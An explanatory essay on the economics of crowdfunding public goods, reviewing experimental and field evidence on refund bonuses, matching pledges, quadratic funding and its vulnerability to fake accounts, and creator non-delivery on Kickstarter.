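Cason and Zubrickas ran the first experiment with refund bonuses in 2017. Participants pledged simultaneously, to one project at a time, with bonus rates of 25%, 50% and 75%. As the theory predicts, projects succeeded less often when the rate was very high. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites the experiment as evidence that bonuses increase provision of public goods, but Li, Liu and Swallow, in *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services through Contracts* (2018), read it as showing no significant improvement except in some special settings and periods.

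The results were clearer in Cason and Zubrickas's 2019 laboratory crowdfunding experiment, where bonuses raised the success rate from 30% to 60% when several projects were open at once. The 2021 study by Cason and colleagues used data from 280 Purdue students, including 80 from the 2019 experiment, so the two studies are not fully independent. Each project again had to raise 300 experimental dollars within two minutes, and two projects with different bonus rules were always open.

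| Bonus if the campaign failed | Campaigns funded | Success rate | Average raised by halfway | Average shortfall of failed campaigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 of 170 | 43.5% | 164 | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 133 of 220 | 60.5% | 165 | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 154 of 230 | 67.0% | 234 | 50 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly, the early bonus by more than half. The difference between the two bonuses was not statistically significant. People who had pledged early to earn a bonus kept pledging after it expired, and campaigns continued to collect money in the second minute.

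Cason and colleagues also tried five other designs, with four groups each. Success rates ranged from 48% to 63%, but only two designs did significantly better than no bonus. One paid a fixed 6 dollars to anyone who had pledged at least 30, and the other paid 6 dollars to the first five people who pledged at least 50. Halving the early bonus to 10% produced a success rate of only 49%.

The study shows that bonuses can help a group fund a good project. It did not test whether they would also lead people to fund bad ones, because every project in the study was worth funding.

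### Why the bonus should reward early pledges

A bonus that pays the same for early and late pledges gives people a reason to wait. *Designing Refund Bonus Schemes for Provision Point Mechanism in Civic Crowdfunding* (Damle, Moti and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as a race condition, in which everyone waits to see how the campaign goes and then tries to pledge just before the deadline.

Something similar happened in the 2021 experiment by Cason and colleagues, who recorded when each campaign first came close enough to its target for one person to gain by paying the rest. With the 20% bonus on all pledges, 94% of campaigns reached that point, compared with 65% without a bonus. But half of them reached it only after 110 of the 120 seconds, which left little time to settle who would pay. With the early bonus, the median time to reach it was 58 seconds.

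Chandra and colleagues proposed a more elaborate solution in 2016. Contributors receive securities for their pledges, and each security pays one unit if the project fails. The price rises as the market issues more securities, so an early pledge buys more of them than a late one of the same size. For example, the first villager to pledge 9 might receive 12 securities, while a later villager who pledges 9 might receive only 10. If the campaign failed, the first would get back 12, a bonus of 3, and the later one would get back 10, a bonus of 1.

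Damle and colleagues object that such a market is hard to explain to ordinary contributors and expensive to run as a smart contract. They propose dividing a fixed bonus budget by the size of each pledge and how early it arrives. In the cheapest of their three formulas, each contributor's share is proportional to their pledge plus a credit, which shrinks by a constant factor with each new contributor. Suppose the budget is 18, five villagers pledge 9 each, and the credit starts at 10 and halves each time. Their bonuses would be about 5.3, 3.9, 3.2, 2.9 and 2.7. In simulations, this formula funded projects about as reliably as the securities did. The simulations didn't involve real people, whereas the simple one-minute cutoff worked with real people in the laboratory.

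### Who pays for the bonuses

An organiser can cover the bonuses by asking for more than the project costs. If he charges the ten villagers 10 each for the road that costs 90, he makes 10 when all of them pledge and loses 18 when one refuses. He needs to succeed about 64% of the time to break even.

Cason and colleagues similarly used their results to calculate the organiser's average profit per campaign, including failed campaigns. They kept the target at 300 and assumed that the project would cost the organiser 273 or 250 to deliver.

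| Bonus | Profit if the project costs 273 | Profit if the project costs 250 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 25.4 |
| 20% of all pledges | 3.1 | 17.0 |
| 20% of early pledges | 16.4 | 31.8 |

The bonus on all pledges raised the success rate but would have left the organiser worse off. The early bonus would have roughly paid for itself, although its advantage over no bonus is within the margin of error in both columns. Li and colleagues found the same conflict of interest in laboratory tests, where groups could fund up to six units of a good. The bonuses raised contributors' share of the possible gains from 39% to as much as 70%, but the producer lost money under four of the five schemes.

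Someone else could take the risk of paying the bonuses. Cason and Zubrickas calculate that a crowdfunding platform could finance them with a 6% surcharge on successful campaigns. Li and colleagues suggest that a wealthy donor might guarantee the bonuses instead of offering to match other people's gifts. The donor would then pay only if the campaign failed.

Offering a bonus may also show contributors that a project is good, because the expected cost is lower for an organiser who is more likely to succeed. If a failed campaign would owe 1,000 in bonuses, an organiser with a 90% chance of success expects to pay 100, while one with a 30% chance expects to pay 700. If the offer would bring in an extra 400, only the first organiser gains by making it. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas make this argument in *Signaling Quality*, published in *Management Science*, and report an experiment that supports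 it.

### Trials with real money

In a 2014 field trial in Rhode Island, Li and colleagues asked residents to help pay a farmer to delay cutting a ten-acre hayfield so that bobolinks, a declining songbird species, could nest there. They expected the field to cost around $5,000. They posted 2,000 letters, about a quarter of which were undeliverable. If the appeal failed, everyone who gave would get a refund, and those in three of the five groups would also get a bonus of $20 or $40 if they had given at least a stated minimum of $40 or $60.

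The appeal raised $4,377 from 66 people. Neither bonus significantly increased the likelihood of giving, and the $40 bonus reduced the average gift among donors by about $32. Li and colleagues think the $40 bonus encouraged people to give just enough to qualify. A resident who gave $40 for a $40 bonus would get $80 back if the appeal failed, and she may have valued that more than the benefit to the birds if it succeeded.

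The other known campaigns were much smaller and had no comparison group. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* (2023), a post by Yaseen Mowzer on the forum LessWrong, lists the four he knew of. One succeeded, raising $300 from 20 people for the Center for Election Science, a voting-reform charity.

Panickssery describes another campaign in *dominant assurance contract experiment 2 berkeley house*. He offered to review a book if ten people sent him $20 each, and to return $25 to each of them if fewer did. Nine people paid, so he lost $45. He then tried to raise $700 for a house dinner in Berkeley, which also failed, though the payment links didn't work for the first few days. The fourth campaign, on the prediction-market site Manifold, missed its target of 2,500 in play money to give the site a dark mode. The site got one anyway, so the people who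 didn't contribute lost nothing.

Mowzer's post launched a fifth campaign, which asked for $629 to pay for a month's work on a platform for such contracts. He later reported that it raised $2,172.67 and that donations picked up after Tabarrok promoted the project on his blog. People kept giving after the campaign reached its target, when they could no longer earn a bonus, so many of them probably wanted to support the idea. Mowzer launched the platform, EnsureDone, in November 2023.

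This evidence is very thin. Two of the five small campaigns succeeded, and those two together raised less than $2,500. The only trial with a comparison group found no clear benefit. Tabarrok asked for a crowdfunding site willing to run a field experiment in Marginal Revolution's *Better Crowdfunding*, which announced the 2021 results. He still cited laboratory experiments as the test of the mechanism when he summarised the research in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026).

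Mowzer thinks people who produce public goods haven't heard of refund bonuses. The law may be another obstacle. One reader called Panickssery's dinner offer a scam, and another asked whether it was illegal. Commenters on Mowzer's post disagreed about whether a bonus would count as a security under American law, and one suspected that legal requirements were the main reason no crowdfunding platform had offered bonuses.

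### Pledging in the hope of failure

Bonuses might attract people who don't want the project. Someone with no use for the road could pledge 10 to earn a bonus of 2, which is a good bet if she thinks the campaign has less than a one in six chance of succeeding. If enough people do this, the campaign succeeds and they have to pay for a road they don't want. Mowzer expects people to learn that such bets are foolish. He also argues that speculators help a slow campaign by moving it closer to its target.

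Pledging just to collect the failure bonus is much safer when a campaign is far from its target and about to close. One commenter on Mowzer's post predicted that traders would push hopeless campaigns up to about half their target and stop there, which would cost the organisers money and make it harder to see which projects people wanted. Paying bonuses only on early pledges makes this riskier, because the outcome is still uncertain when people have to commit. But the pledges also have to be binding. Participants in the 2021 experiment couldn't withdraw theirs, whereas a Kickstarter backer could pledge early for the bonus and cancel if the project seemed likely to succeed.

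### Organisers who avoid paying

An organiser can reduce his risk by setting an easy target. He might ask for 50 towards a road that costs 90, collect the money and then be unable to build it. Another commenter pointed out that this is tempting if missing the target costs the organiser more than failing to deliver. The commenter suggested holding the bonus money in escrow until the organiser delivers, but someone would then have to judge whether he had.

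An organiser who is slightly short could also make up the difference himself. Panickssery could have avoided his $45 loss by giving a friend $20 to send in as the tenth contributor, although he would then have had to write the review. Making up the difference this way weakens the incentive to pledge, even though the contributors get what they paid for.

Suppose nine villagers have pledged 9 each and the tenth refuses. The organiser can pay the missing 9 or pay 18 in bonuses, so he pays the 9 and builds the road. The tenth villager gets a road worth 15 for nothing, instead of gaining 6 by pledging. If two refuse, covering the shortfall costs the organiser 18 and the bonuses only 16, so he lets the campaign fail. A villager who understands this knows that nine pledges are enough, so pledging is no longer her best choice if she expects the other nine to pledge.

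## Do matching pledges draw out more giving?

A matching pledge adds to what people give, whereas a refund bonus pays them when a campaign fails. The match can come from an outside donor, with or without a threshold, or from other members of the group. Ahles, Lahey and Palma put the amount donated under matching schemes in the United States at roughly $2–3 billion a year.

### When members match one another

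Suppose three members of the four-person game have each promised to add one point for every point the fourth gives. Each point she gives then returns 1.6 points to her, as it does under binding schedules that match the average, so she gains by giving.

If all four make this promise, each can give 5 points unprompted and add 15 to match the others. Each then contributes 20 in total and earns 32. The promises cover only what people give unprompted, which the economist Joel Guttman calls flat contributions. If they also covered the matching points, the players would have to match each other's matches without end. Because the promises exclude matching points, any set of promises and flat contributions leads to exactly one result, so nobody has to choose between fixed points.

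A player's reason for offering to match is less obvious. If one player withdraws her promise to match and the other three keep theirs, each point one of the three gives still puts three points into the project and returns 1.2 to the giver. The three therefore keep giving until their points run out, and the player who withdrew can end up with 44 points.

A less generous promise removes this temptation. If each player offers slightly more than half a point, one flat point puts slightly more than 2.5 into the project, which is just enough to repay the giver. If any player withdraws her offer, the others' return drops to about 0.8 and they stop giving, so she ends up with about 20 points instead of 32.

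Guttman (1978), in *Understanding Collective Action*, predicted that identical, fully informed people who match one another will provide a public good efficiently without coercion. Guttman (1982), in *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action*, sets out a more general version in which players first choose matching rates and then flat contributions. If the rates that the others offer a player add up to r, she pays only

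1 / (1 + r)

for each unit of the good. In a group of four who match one for one, r is 3 and the price is a quarter. Each member then wants more of the good until another unit is worth only a quarter of its cost to her, which is where it is worth exactly its full cost to the four together.

In Guttman's model, each extra unit of the good is worth less than the last. Someone who cuts their matching rate therefore always reduces how much of the good the others want, whereas a player in the four-person game could withdraw a one-for-one offer and lose nothing. Guttman finds that identical people settle on one-for-one matching if their wealth doesn't affect how much of the good they want. If people want more of it as they get richer, matching is less profitable and the group ends up with less of the good.

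Players who promise to match must be able to commit themselves, since once the others have given, a player who breaks her promise saves a point and loses only 0.4. Guttman argues that people who deal with each other indefinitely will keep such promises, because otherwise nobody would believe their next offer. Strangers would need escrow or a program to enforce theirs. The flat contributions need no enforcement, because the matching offers already make them worthwhile.

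In *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*, Guttman reports laboratory results that support the model. People's contributions tended to rise together, whereas under the conventional theory people give less when others give more.

Players can also offer to pay each other directly for cooperating, as in Andreoni and Varian's *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners’ Dilemma* (1999). In the version where mutual cooperation earns each player 2 and mutual defection earns each 1, a player always gains 1 by defecting, so an offer of slightly more than 1 makes cooperation the better choice. If both players make that offer, the payments cancel out and both earn 2. If one player withdrew her offer, she would still be paid to cooperate, but the other would defect, leaving her with only about 1.

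Cooperation rose from about one third to two thirds when Andreoni and Varian let players in a prisoner's dilemma commit to paying each other for cooperating. They call the support for the mechanism encouraging, though they also saw signs that people cared about cooperation and equality for their own sake. The mechanism requires that players be bound to pay and that someone be able to verify that the other player cooperated. Charness, Frechette and Qin (2005) point out that Varian's general 1994 version solves the prisoner's dilemma only for certain payoffs.

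### When an outside donor matches everyone

An outside donor can improve the terms for contributors by offering to match their gifts, without asking them to promise each other anything. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) reports the largest early test of such offers. In August 2005, Karlan and List wrote to 50,083 past donors to a liberal American charity. Two thirds of the letters offered a match of one, two or three dollars for each dollar given.

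| Match offered | Share who gave | Given per letter | Received per letter, including the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | $0.81 | $0.81 |
| 1:1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $1.87 |
| 2:1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $3.08 |
| 3:1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $3.75 |

Taken together, the matching offers raised the number of donors by 22% and the money they gave by 19%. The average gift hardly changed. Raising the ratio above 1:1 had no significant effect, even though it cut the cost of getting a dollar to the charity from 50 cents to 25. The whole increase came from states that had voted for George W. Bush, where giving per letter rose by 55%.

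The letters without a match also didn't mention a large donor, so people may have responded to the news that somebody was willing to give a lot of money, and cared little about the match ratio.

Huck and Rasul (2010) separated these two effects in *Matched Fundraising*. In June 2006 the Bavarian State Opera wrote to its customers to raise money for a project for disadvantaged children. The four groups below received 14,000 of these letters. Some letters mentioned no lead donor, some announced that a donor would give €60,000, and the rest said the donor would match gifts up to that sum.

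| Letter | Average gift | Average received, including the match |
|---|---|---|
| No lead donor | €74.3 | €74.3 |
| €60,000 gift announced | €132 | €132 |
| 50% match | €101 | €151 |
| 100% match | €92.3 | €185 |

People gave most when the donor's money came with no condition. The matching letters drew replies from 4.2% of recipients, compared with 3.5% for the announced gift. That difference was not statistically significant, and it did not make up for the smaller gifts under matching. Multiplying the response rate by the average gift gives about €4.60 per letter for the announced gift, €4.20 for the 50% match and €3.90 for the 100% match.

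Both matches still brought in larger gifts than a letter that mentioned no donor, the comparison Karlan and List made. So the two experiments agree, and much of the increase Karlan and List found may have come from mentioning a donor. Huck and Rasul advise charities to announce a large gift instead of using it as a match, if they are free to choose. If the donor insists on matching, the charity still does better by accepting the money than by refusing it.

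A smaller trial supports the same conclusion. In *Matching and Challenge Gifts to Charity*, Rondeau and List (2008) divided 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club in British Columbia into four groups of 750. They sent each supporter a letter promising to refund donations if the group missed its target.

| Letter | Total given | Average gift |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 target | $1,375 | $45.83 |
| $5,000 target, $2,500 already promised | $1,620 | $43.78 |
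| $5,000 target, first $2,500 matched 1:1 | $1,235 | $34.31 |
| $2,500 target | $945 | $27.79 |

The refund made the second and third offers equivalent for a donor. In both, the programme would go ahead only if supporters gave $2,500, and they would get their money back if they gave less. The promised gift still drew $385 more than the match, though with so few donors the difference could be due to chance. No group reached its target.

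Rondeau and List also ran a laboratory version with 240 students, who knew exactly what the public good was worth to them. Average contributions were $7.53 without a lead gift, $6.84 with one and $5.76 with a match. A lead gift seems to help when people are unsure how good a project is and take the gift as a recommendation, but these students had nothing to learn from it.

If that explanation is right, the matching donor's reputation should matter too. In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People’s Donations*, Karlan and List (2014) found that a match raised more when the letters named the Gates Foundation as the matching donor than when the matching donor was anonymous, and that the effect persisted after the matching period.

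### Who gives more, and who gives less

A match can reduce people's own gifts because the charity gets more from each dollar. With a one-for-one match, someone who usually gives $50 can give $30 and the charity still receives $60. Someone who usually gives nothing has no gift to cut, so a match can bring in new donors even while regular donors give less.

The opera trials led to a way to avoid this problem, according to *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match*, a summary of experiments by Huck and colleagues. The charity can match only gifts above a threshold, which can be the same for everyone or set slightly above each person's previous gift. The regular donor in the example might get a match only if she gave at least $60, so she would lose it by cutting back.

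The same summary describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan, in which matching raised total giving by 37%. It attributes the increase to poor donors' greater sensitivity to the price of giving, which a match lowers. Opera customers in Munich, who spent over €400 a year on tickets, may therefore be unusually unresponsive to matching.

The effect of a match also depends on donors' past involvement. *Small matches and charitable giving* (Karlan, List and Shafir, 2011) reports a trial in which active supporters tended to respond well to a match, while lapsed donors did not respond or gave less. The effect can change over time. Karlan and List describe an experiment by Meier in which a 50% match at first made Zurich students more likely to give, but the matched students later gave less than the control group. Rondeau and List report that the match reduced giving overall.

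Goswami and Urminsky call the evidence on matching "extremely mixed" and list about as many studies that found no effect or a negative effect as studies that found a positive one. A charity can't assume that a match will increase giving among its own donors.

### A match that depends on how many people join

In Karlan and List's 2007 trial and in Munich, a gift could be matched no matter how few other people gave, while the Sierra Club's match required the group to reach its target. Anik, Norton and Ariely (2014), in *Contingent match incentives increase donations*, made the match depend on the share of other people who gave. Ariely (2014) explains in *The Power of Matching Donations* that visitors to a donation website learned the charity would match their gifts only if 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of that day's contributors switched to a monthly donation. The 75% condition worked best, with an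 increase of as much as 40%.

This promise works like an assurance contract, except that if too few people give, they lose only the match, not the project. Suppose 100 people can each give $10, and a donor will match every gift if at least 75 people give. If only 74 give, the donor pays nothing. The 75th gift releases $750 in matching money, and each gift after that releases only another $10.

Most people's contributions won't determine whether the condition is met, so this incentive probably can't explain the result on its own. Anik and colleagues attribute it partly to social influence. People may take a 75% condition as a sign that most others are expected to join, while under a 100% condition a single refusal cancels the match.

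### Would the donor have given anyway?

A matching pledge is a conditional commitment only if the matching donor would otherwise keep some of the money. Suppose a woman gives $100 and the donor matches it. If he would have spent his $100 on himself, her gift brings the charity $200. If he would have given the charity $100 anyway, her gift brings it only $100. If he would have given his $100 to another charity, her charity gains $200 but the other loses $100.

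The charity evaluator GiveWell has advised people not to let matching offers affect their giving, because the matching donor will usually give the money anyway. Others see no harm in a match that encourages generosity, but an offer that misleads people about what their gift achieves can also lead them to choose a charity they would otherwise have ranked lower.

Karlan and List state that the matching donors in their field trial made conditional agreements. In their Munich field trial, Huck and Rasul carried out every matching scheme as described, but the same donor had told another group of letter recipients that he would give €60,000 unconditionally. If he kept that promise, an extra euro from someone with a matching letter could not increase his total gift.

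Karlan and List note that some people might see a match as a marketing trick, believing that the matching donor will pay regardless or will not pay at all. If so, their experiment would understate how people respond to a match they believe in, but it would still measure how well letters offering a match work for charities.

A donor who has pledged to match gifts may be tempted to pay even if others don't give, because he wants the charity to have the money. This is the reverse of the problem in Guttman's model, where a player may be tempted not to pay after the others have given. The donor's threat to withhold the money is hard to believe for the same reason as a group's threat to abandon a project that would be useful at any size. He could make the threat more credible by putting the money in escrow, with instructions to return it or send it elsewhere if the public doesn't give. But he has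 little reason to do this if an unconditional gift raises more, as it did in Munich.

### Quadratic funding

Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed a matching rule in 2018 that depends on the number of contributors as well as the amount they give. Under quadratic funding, a project receives

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where each c is one person's contribution. A matching pool pays the difference between this figure and what people gave.

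If four people give $1 each, the project receives 4², or $16, of which the pool pays $12. If one person gives $4, the pool adds nothing. When four people have given equal amounts and one of them gives slightly more, the project receives about four times the extra amount. At a return of 0.4, she gets back 1.6 times what she adds. She would get back the same amount if the other three members matched her one for one, but here the pool pays the match.

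With four equal contributors, the formula also sets the same price as Guttman's model, a quarter of the cost for each. With unequal contributions, the prices differ but still add up to the full cost. If each person gives until another dollar for the project is worth just her own price to her, that dollar is worth exactly a dollar to the group.

That result holds only if the pool is large enough to pay the full matches the formula gives. In practice, organisers have a fixed sum and scale the matches down to fit it. Suppose three projects have each raised $100 and the pool holds $1,020.

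| Contributions | Match under the formula | Match after scaling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people give $1 | $9,900 | $990 |
| 4 people give $25 | $300 | $30 |
| 1 person gives $100 | $0 | $0 |

If one of the four people who gave $25 gives another dollar, the project now gets about 30 cents more in matching money, instead of $3. Almost all of that 30 cents comes out of another project's match, because the organiser pays out the sponsors' whole $1,020 however much contributors give.

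The formula favors projects with more contributors, which makes it vulnerable to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many by creating multiple accounts. If the person who gave $100 divides it among 100 accounts, his project appears to have as much support as the first project. Those two projects then get a match of about $502 each, and the project with four real supporters gets $15. If he also owns his project, he gets his $100 back along with the match.

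Real people can do something similar by colluding. Suppose ten people each own one project, and each gives $1 to every project, including their own. Each owner pays $10 and receives $10, and the formula adds $90 in matching funds to each project before scaling.

Gitcoin, a funding site for open-source software and other projects around the Ethereum blockchain, has run quadratic funding rounds since 2019 and has faced both fake accounts and collusion. It excluded accounts it judged to be fake and introduced Gitcoin Passport, which scores evidence that an account belongs to a distinct person. It also adopted formulas that reduce the match when the same accounts support the same projects. These formulas make collusion less profitable, but they also penalise real communities whose members support the same projects. Nobody can be sure how much matching money was awarded because of fake accounts,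 since the ones Gitcoin failed to detect look like ordinary small donors.

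## What happens after the threshold is met?

Suppose all ten villagers have pledged 9 each and the organiser has collected the 90 he needs for the road. He gains nothing by building it and 90 by keeping the money. Each villager's pledge depended on the other villagers' pledges, but not on anything the organiser would do. Once the pledges reach the threshold, the villagers have to pay and can only trust him to build the road.

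Economists call this moral hazard, a situation in which someone can misuse other people's money because the owners can't watch or stop him. On Kickstarter it lasts for months, because creators (the site's term for organisers) receive the money well before they deliver the rewards. Wessel, Gleasure and Kauffman (2021), in *Sustainability of Rewards-based Crowdfunding*, found that creators planned on average to deliver their first reward 55 days after the campaign closed and the last one 73 days after that.

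### How often creators fail to deliver

The usual figure is that about 9% of funded Kickstarter projects don't deliver. It comes from *Delivery Rates on Kickstarter* (Mollick, 2015). Mollick worked with the site to survey 456,751 backers of projects from 2009 to May 2015, and 47,188 (10.3%) replied, covering 30,323 projects.

Mollick counted a backer as reporting a failure if she expected never to get her reward or had received something other than what the creator promised. Backers of the same project sometimes disagreed, so the failure rate depends on how many of them had to report a failure. It was 8.6% of projects if at least half of those who replied had to, 5.6% if all had to, and 9.95% if one was enough. Allowing for other uncertainties, he gives a range of 5% to 14%. Projects averaged only 1.56 replies each, so many were classified on the basis of one backer's answer.

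Backers of projects that failed completely got at least some money back only about 13% of the time, according to Motherboard. Mollick found few signs at the time of funding that a project would fail, so backers had little chance of avoiding such projects.

The survey's treatment of undelivered rewards is a more serious weakness than its response rate. GamesIndustry.biz's *9% of Kickstarter projects fail* reported that 18.8% of respondents had not received their reward but still expected it, and that Mollick did not count them as let down. If none of them ever received it, the share of disappointed backers would have been 26% instead of 7.2%.

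*What can Kickstarter teach us about goal completion*, a post on LessWrong, checked what happened to 100 video games funded in 2014. Of these, 68 came out, 28 apparently never did, and 4 were unclear. Only one of the 28 still seemed to be in progress. Mollick's rate for video games was about 12%. The two figures measure slightly different things, since a backer might receive a T-shirt but no game, and with a sample of only 100, the true share of unreleased games could be anywhere from about 20% to 37%. Games also take a long time to make. Still, 9% is probably too low for the site as a whole, and nobody seems to have repeated the survey on a similar scale. A guest post on Kickstarter's site by Brandon Rollins, whose employer ships rewards for creators, still relied on Mollick's range in 2026.

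Creators can also break a promise while delivering the product. Blaseg, Schulze and Skiera (2020), in *Consumer Protection on Kickstarter*, studied game and technology campaigns that advertised a discount for backers. Three quarters of these campaigns did not provide the discount. More than 500,000 backers lost an average of $45.72 between 2009 and 2016. A survey about missing rewards would not have detected these losses.

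### Why creators set low targets

An all-or-nothing rule is meant to protect backers from paying for an underfunded project. But the creator chooses the target, and setting it high can only reduce what she collects, because she gets nothing if pledges fall short.

Suppose a project needs 90, and the creator thinks she is equally likely to raise 60, 80 or 100. With a target of 90, she gets paid a third of the time, and whenever she is paid, she has enough. With a target of 50, she always gets paid, but two thirds of the time she gets less than the project needs. Setting the target low doesn't limit what she can collect, since she keeps everything raised above it. Backers don't know what the project costs, so they can't easily tell that 50 is too little.

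A low target also makes a campaign look successful sooner. Wessel and colleagues cite Kickstarter figures showing that only 7% of campaigns fail after passing 40% of their target. Our creator would pass that mark at 20 instead of 36. People who arrive after she has reached the target may see less need to check the project themselves, because so many others have already approved of it.

Wessel and colleagues studied the effects of low targets using data on 389,064 Kickstarter campaigns. They predicted a target for each campaign from features such as its category, timetable and reward prices. About one campaign in eight had a target far below the prediction. These campaigns were over 18% more likely to be funded and over 2% less likely to satisfy their backers. The results were similar when the researchers compared closely matched campaigns.

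The second result is weaker than the first. The researchers had no record of what backers received, so they used software to score the tone of comments backers posted in the year after the rewards were due. Only about half of the successful campaigns had comments to score. The predictions also explained only 40% of the variation in targets, so some of the "meagre" targets may belong to projects that needed little money.

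Backers were generally happier when a campaign raised far more than its target, but the difference was smaller when the target was low. This counts against the idea that low targets are harmless as long as the money comes in anyway.

Fees may make even an honest target too low. Rollins says that Kickstarter and its payment partners take 8 to 10% of what a campaign raises, so an organiser who asked for exactly 90 would have at most 83 to spend on the road.

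Raising more money doesn't always help, either. The Coolest Cooler, a portable drinks cooler, raised $13.3 million from more than 62,000 backers in 2014. Its founder then discovered that each cooler cost much more to build than the $200 he had initially charged, and more than 20,000 backers never got their coolers. When a creator loses money on every unit, each extra backer increases the shortfall, and a minimum target doesn't prevent this.

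### What creators owe, and what happens if they don't deliver

Kickstarter's terms treat a successful campaign as a contract between the creator and the backers. At the time of the board game case described below, the terms required creators to refund anyone whose reward they could not deliver. Tubefilter's *Kickstarter Aims To Hold Creators More Responsible With Updated Terms* (2014) reported that the site had specified that creators who can't finish must "make every reasonable effort" to reach the best possible conclusion for backers. The current guidance, in Kickstarter's *If I am unable to complete my project as promised*, says this should include offering refunds and explaining how they spent the money. The site does not pay the refunds itself. Kickstarter also warns in its help pages that it "is not a store", which makes it harder to say when an unsuccessful project has broken a promise.

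Few backers have reason to sue. The average respondent in Mollick's survey had pledged $76.43, far less than a lawyer would cost. A backer who sued would also be paying for a lawsuit that might help all the others, so enforcement is itself a public good.

Governments have occasionally taken action over campaigns that raised money but did not deliver. Erik Chevalier raised money on Kickstarter for a board game called *The Doom That Came to Atlantic City*, cancelled it in June 2013 and said he wanted to repay everyone eventually. The US Federal Trade Commission accused him of deceiving his backers. Fortune (2015) reported that the settlement barred him from misrepresenting future campaigns and ordered him to pay $111,793.71, but that the payment was suspended. Few if any backers got their money back. Washington State won fines against the company behind a campaign for Asylum Playing Cards,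 which had not delivered its rewards. A 2019 settlement in Oregon made Coolest Cooler backers who had received nothing eligible for $20 each, about a tenth of the original price.

Penalties like these might deter fraud, but they don't do much to help people who have already paid, because a creator who has spent the money can't return it.

Kickstarter's own penalties work through reputation. It can bar creators from running another campaign until they make a good-faith effort to put things right. In February 2025 it announced that it would also notify backers of "significant fulfillment failures" and show creators' track records on their project pages (Roth, *Kickstarter will alert backers when a project has failed*). This should help backers avoid repeat offenders, but it does little to deter creators who don't plan to run another campaign. Many creators are also new to the site. Those in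 Wessel and colleagues' data had launched an average of only 0.6 earlier projects.

Some projects are still stalling. Rollins describes two that had raised a combined $3.2 million before the board game publisher CMON took them over in 2024. More than a year later, backers hadn't received an update.

### Paying the creator after delivery

The failure of the Zano drone shows what can happen when a company has been paid by some customers and not yet by others. Before going into liquidation, its maker, Torquing Group, shipped a few hundred drones to people who had ordered through its website with PayPal, rather than to Kickstarter backers. According to Fortune's *PayPal to Drop Purchase Protection for Crowdfunding Projects* (2016), it did so because PayPal was holding back the money from those orders. Torquing already had the Kickstarter money, so shipping to those backers would have brought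 in no more.

*A Theory of Crowdfunding* (Strausz, 2017) analyses how withholding money from a project's creator could prevent theft. In the model, the creator has no money of her own and can either make the product or run off with what she has received. If she runs off, she keeps only a share of the money and loses the rest to fines or the cost of hiding the theft.

Suppose a game costs 6,000 to develop and 4 per copy to make, and buyers will pay 10 for it. It is worth making if at least 1,000 people want it. Suppose a creator who runs off keeps half of what she was paid. The table compares paying her everything at once with paying her the 6,000 for development first and the rest after she develops the game.

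| Buyers | Profit from making the game | Gain from running off if paid everything at once | Gain from running off if paid 6,000 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 7,500 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| 6,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |

If she gets everything at once, the game needs 6,000 buyers before honesty pays as well as theft. If buyers withhold part of the money, 1,500 are enough. In Strausz's formula, the number of buyers needed is

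(1 + α) × the number at which the project breaks even,

where α is the share that a thief can keep, here one half.

Withholding doesn't solve the problem completely. A game that 1,200 people want would be worth making, but with a target of 1,200, the creator would be better off running away with the money. The target has to be 1,500 to prevent this, so the game never gets made.

Projects that need more cash early need a higher target. Suppose the factory wants payment in advance, so the creator also needs the 4 per copy before she delivers anything. With 1,500 buyers, she would hold 12,000 and could run off with 6,000, twice her profit from finishing. The target would have to rise to 2,250. If the project needs all the money before delivery, none can be withheld.

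Strausz finds that the target can be lower if the creator doesn't know exactly how much she would earn by delivering. Suppose she knows only that she has passed a target of 1,000 buyers, and thinks 1,000 and 2,000 are equally likely. Making the game would earn her either 0 or 6,000, an average of 3,000, which equals what she could steal. A creator who knew she had only 1,000 buyers would take the money without making the game.

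Kickstarter shows everyone the total and pays it out after the campaign, but Strausz argues that buyers can achieve much the same result as deferring payment and hiding the total if some of them wait. In the example, 600 people could pledge 10 each, which covers the 6,000 for development, while another 900 wait to buy the finished game. The creator gets the 9,000 from those waiting only if she finishes the game, and she can't be sure how many of them there are. *Learning Through Crowdfunding* (2017) likewise argues that a company has less reason to divert the money when its campaign raises more, since strong early demand suggests more customers later.

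With a public good such as a road or a statue, people who didn't pledge can use it for free once it exists. The organiser therefore has no later sales to lose, so somebody has to withhold the money deliberately.

Economists also dispute the result for ordinary products. Hurkens and Ellman (2018), in a comment on Strausz's article, say that his conclusion depends on letting consumers back out after learning the creator's true costs, which makes little sense in a model of fraud. They show that tolerating some risk of fraud can work better than ruling it out, and that the best design generally has to hide information, including prices, from consumers, which ordinary crowdfunding can't do. The basic argument for holding money back doesn't depend on this dispute.

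Some platforms have deferred payments to creators. Strausz gives the example of PledgeMusic, a site for musicians that held back part of the money to prevent fraud. But PledgeMusic collapsed in 2019 while it still owed artists money from their campaigns. Deferring payment protects backers from the creator only if the party holding the money can be trusted.

### Releasing the money in stages

A creator can get cash early without getting all of it at once. Suppose the buyers of the game split the 6,000 for development into three payments of 2,000, and make each later payment only when the previous stage is complete. The most she can take at any point without finishing is half of one payment, or 1,000. A profit of 1,000 is therefore enough to make finishing worthwhile, and that takes 1,167 buyers, compared with 1,500 when she received the whole 6,000 first.

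In theory, the smaller the stages, the closer the number gets to 1,000, but somebody has to check every stage, and a creator may be able to produce a convincing demonstration without having done much of the work. A road, which is either there or not, is also easier to check than a half-finished game.

The contributors could vote on whether a stage is complete, but each would have little reason to study the evidence. In a group of 1,500, a single vote will almost never decide the result, and everyone benefits if someone else checks the evidence. Strausz mentions an older version of this worry, that a crowd of investors will monitor a business badly because each leaves it to the others.

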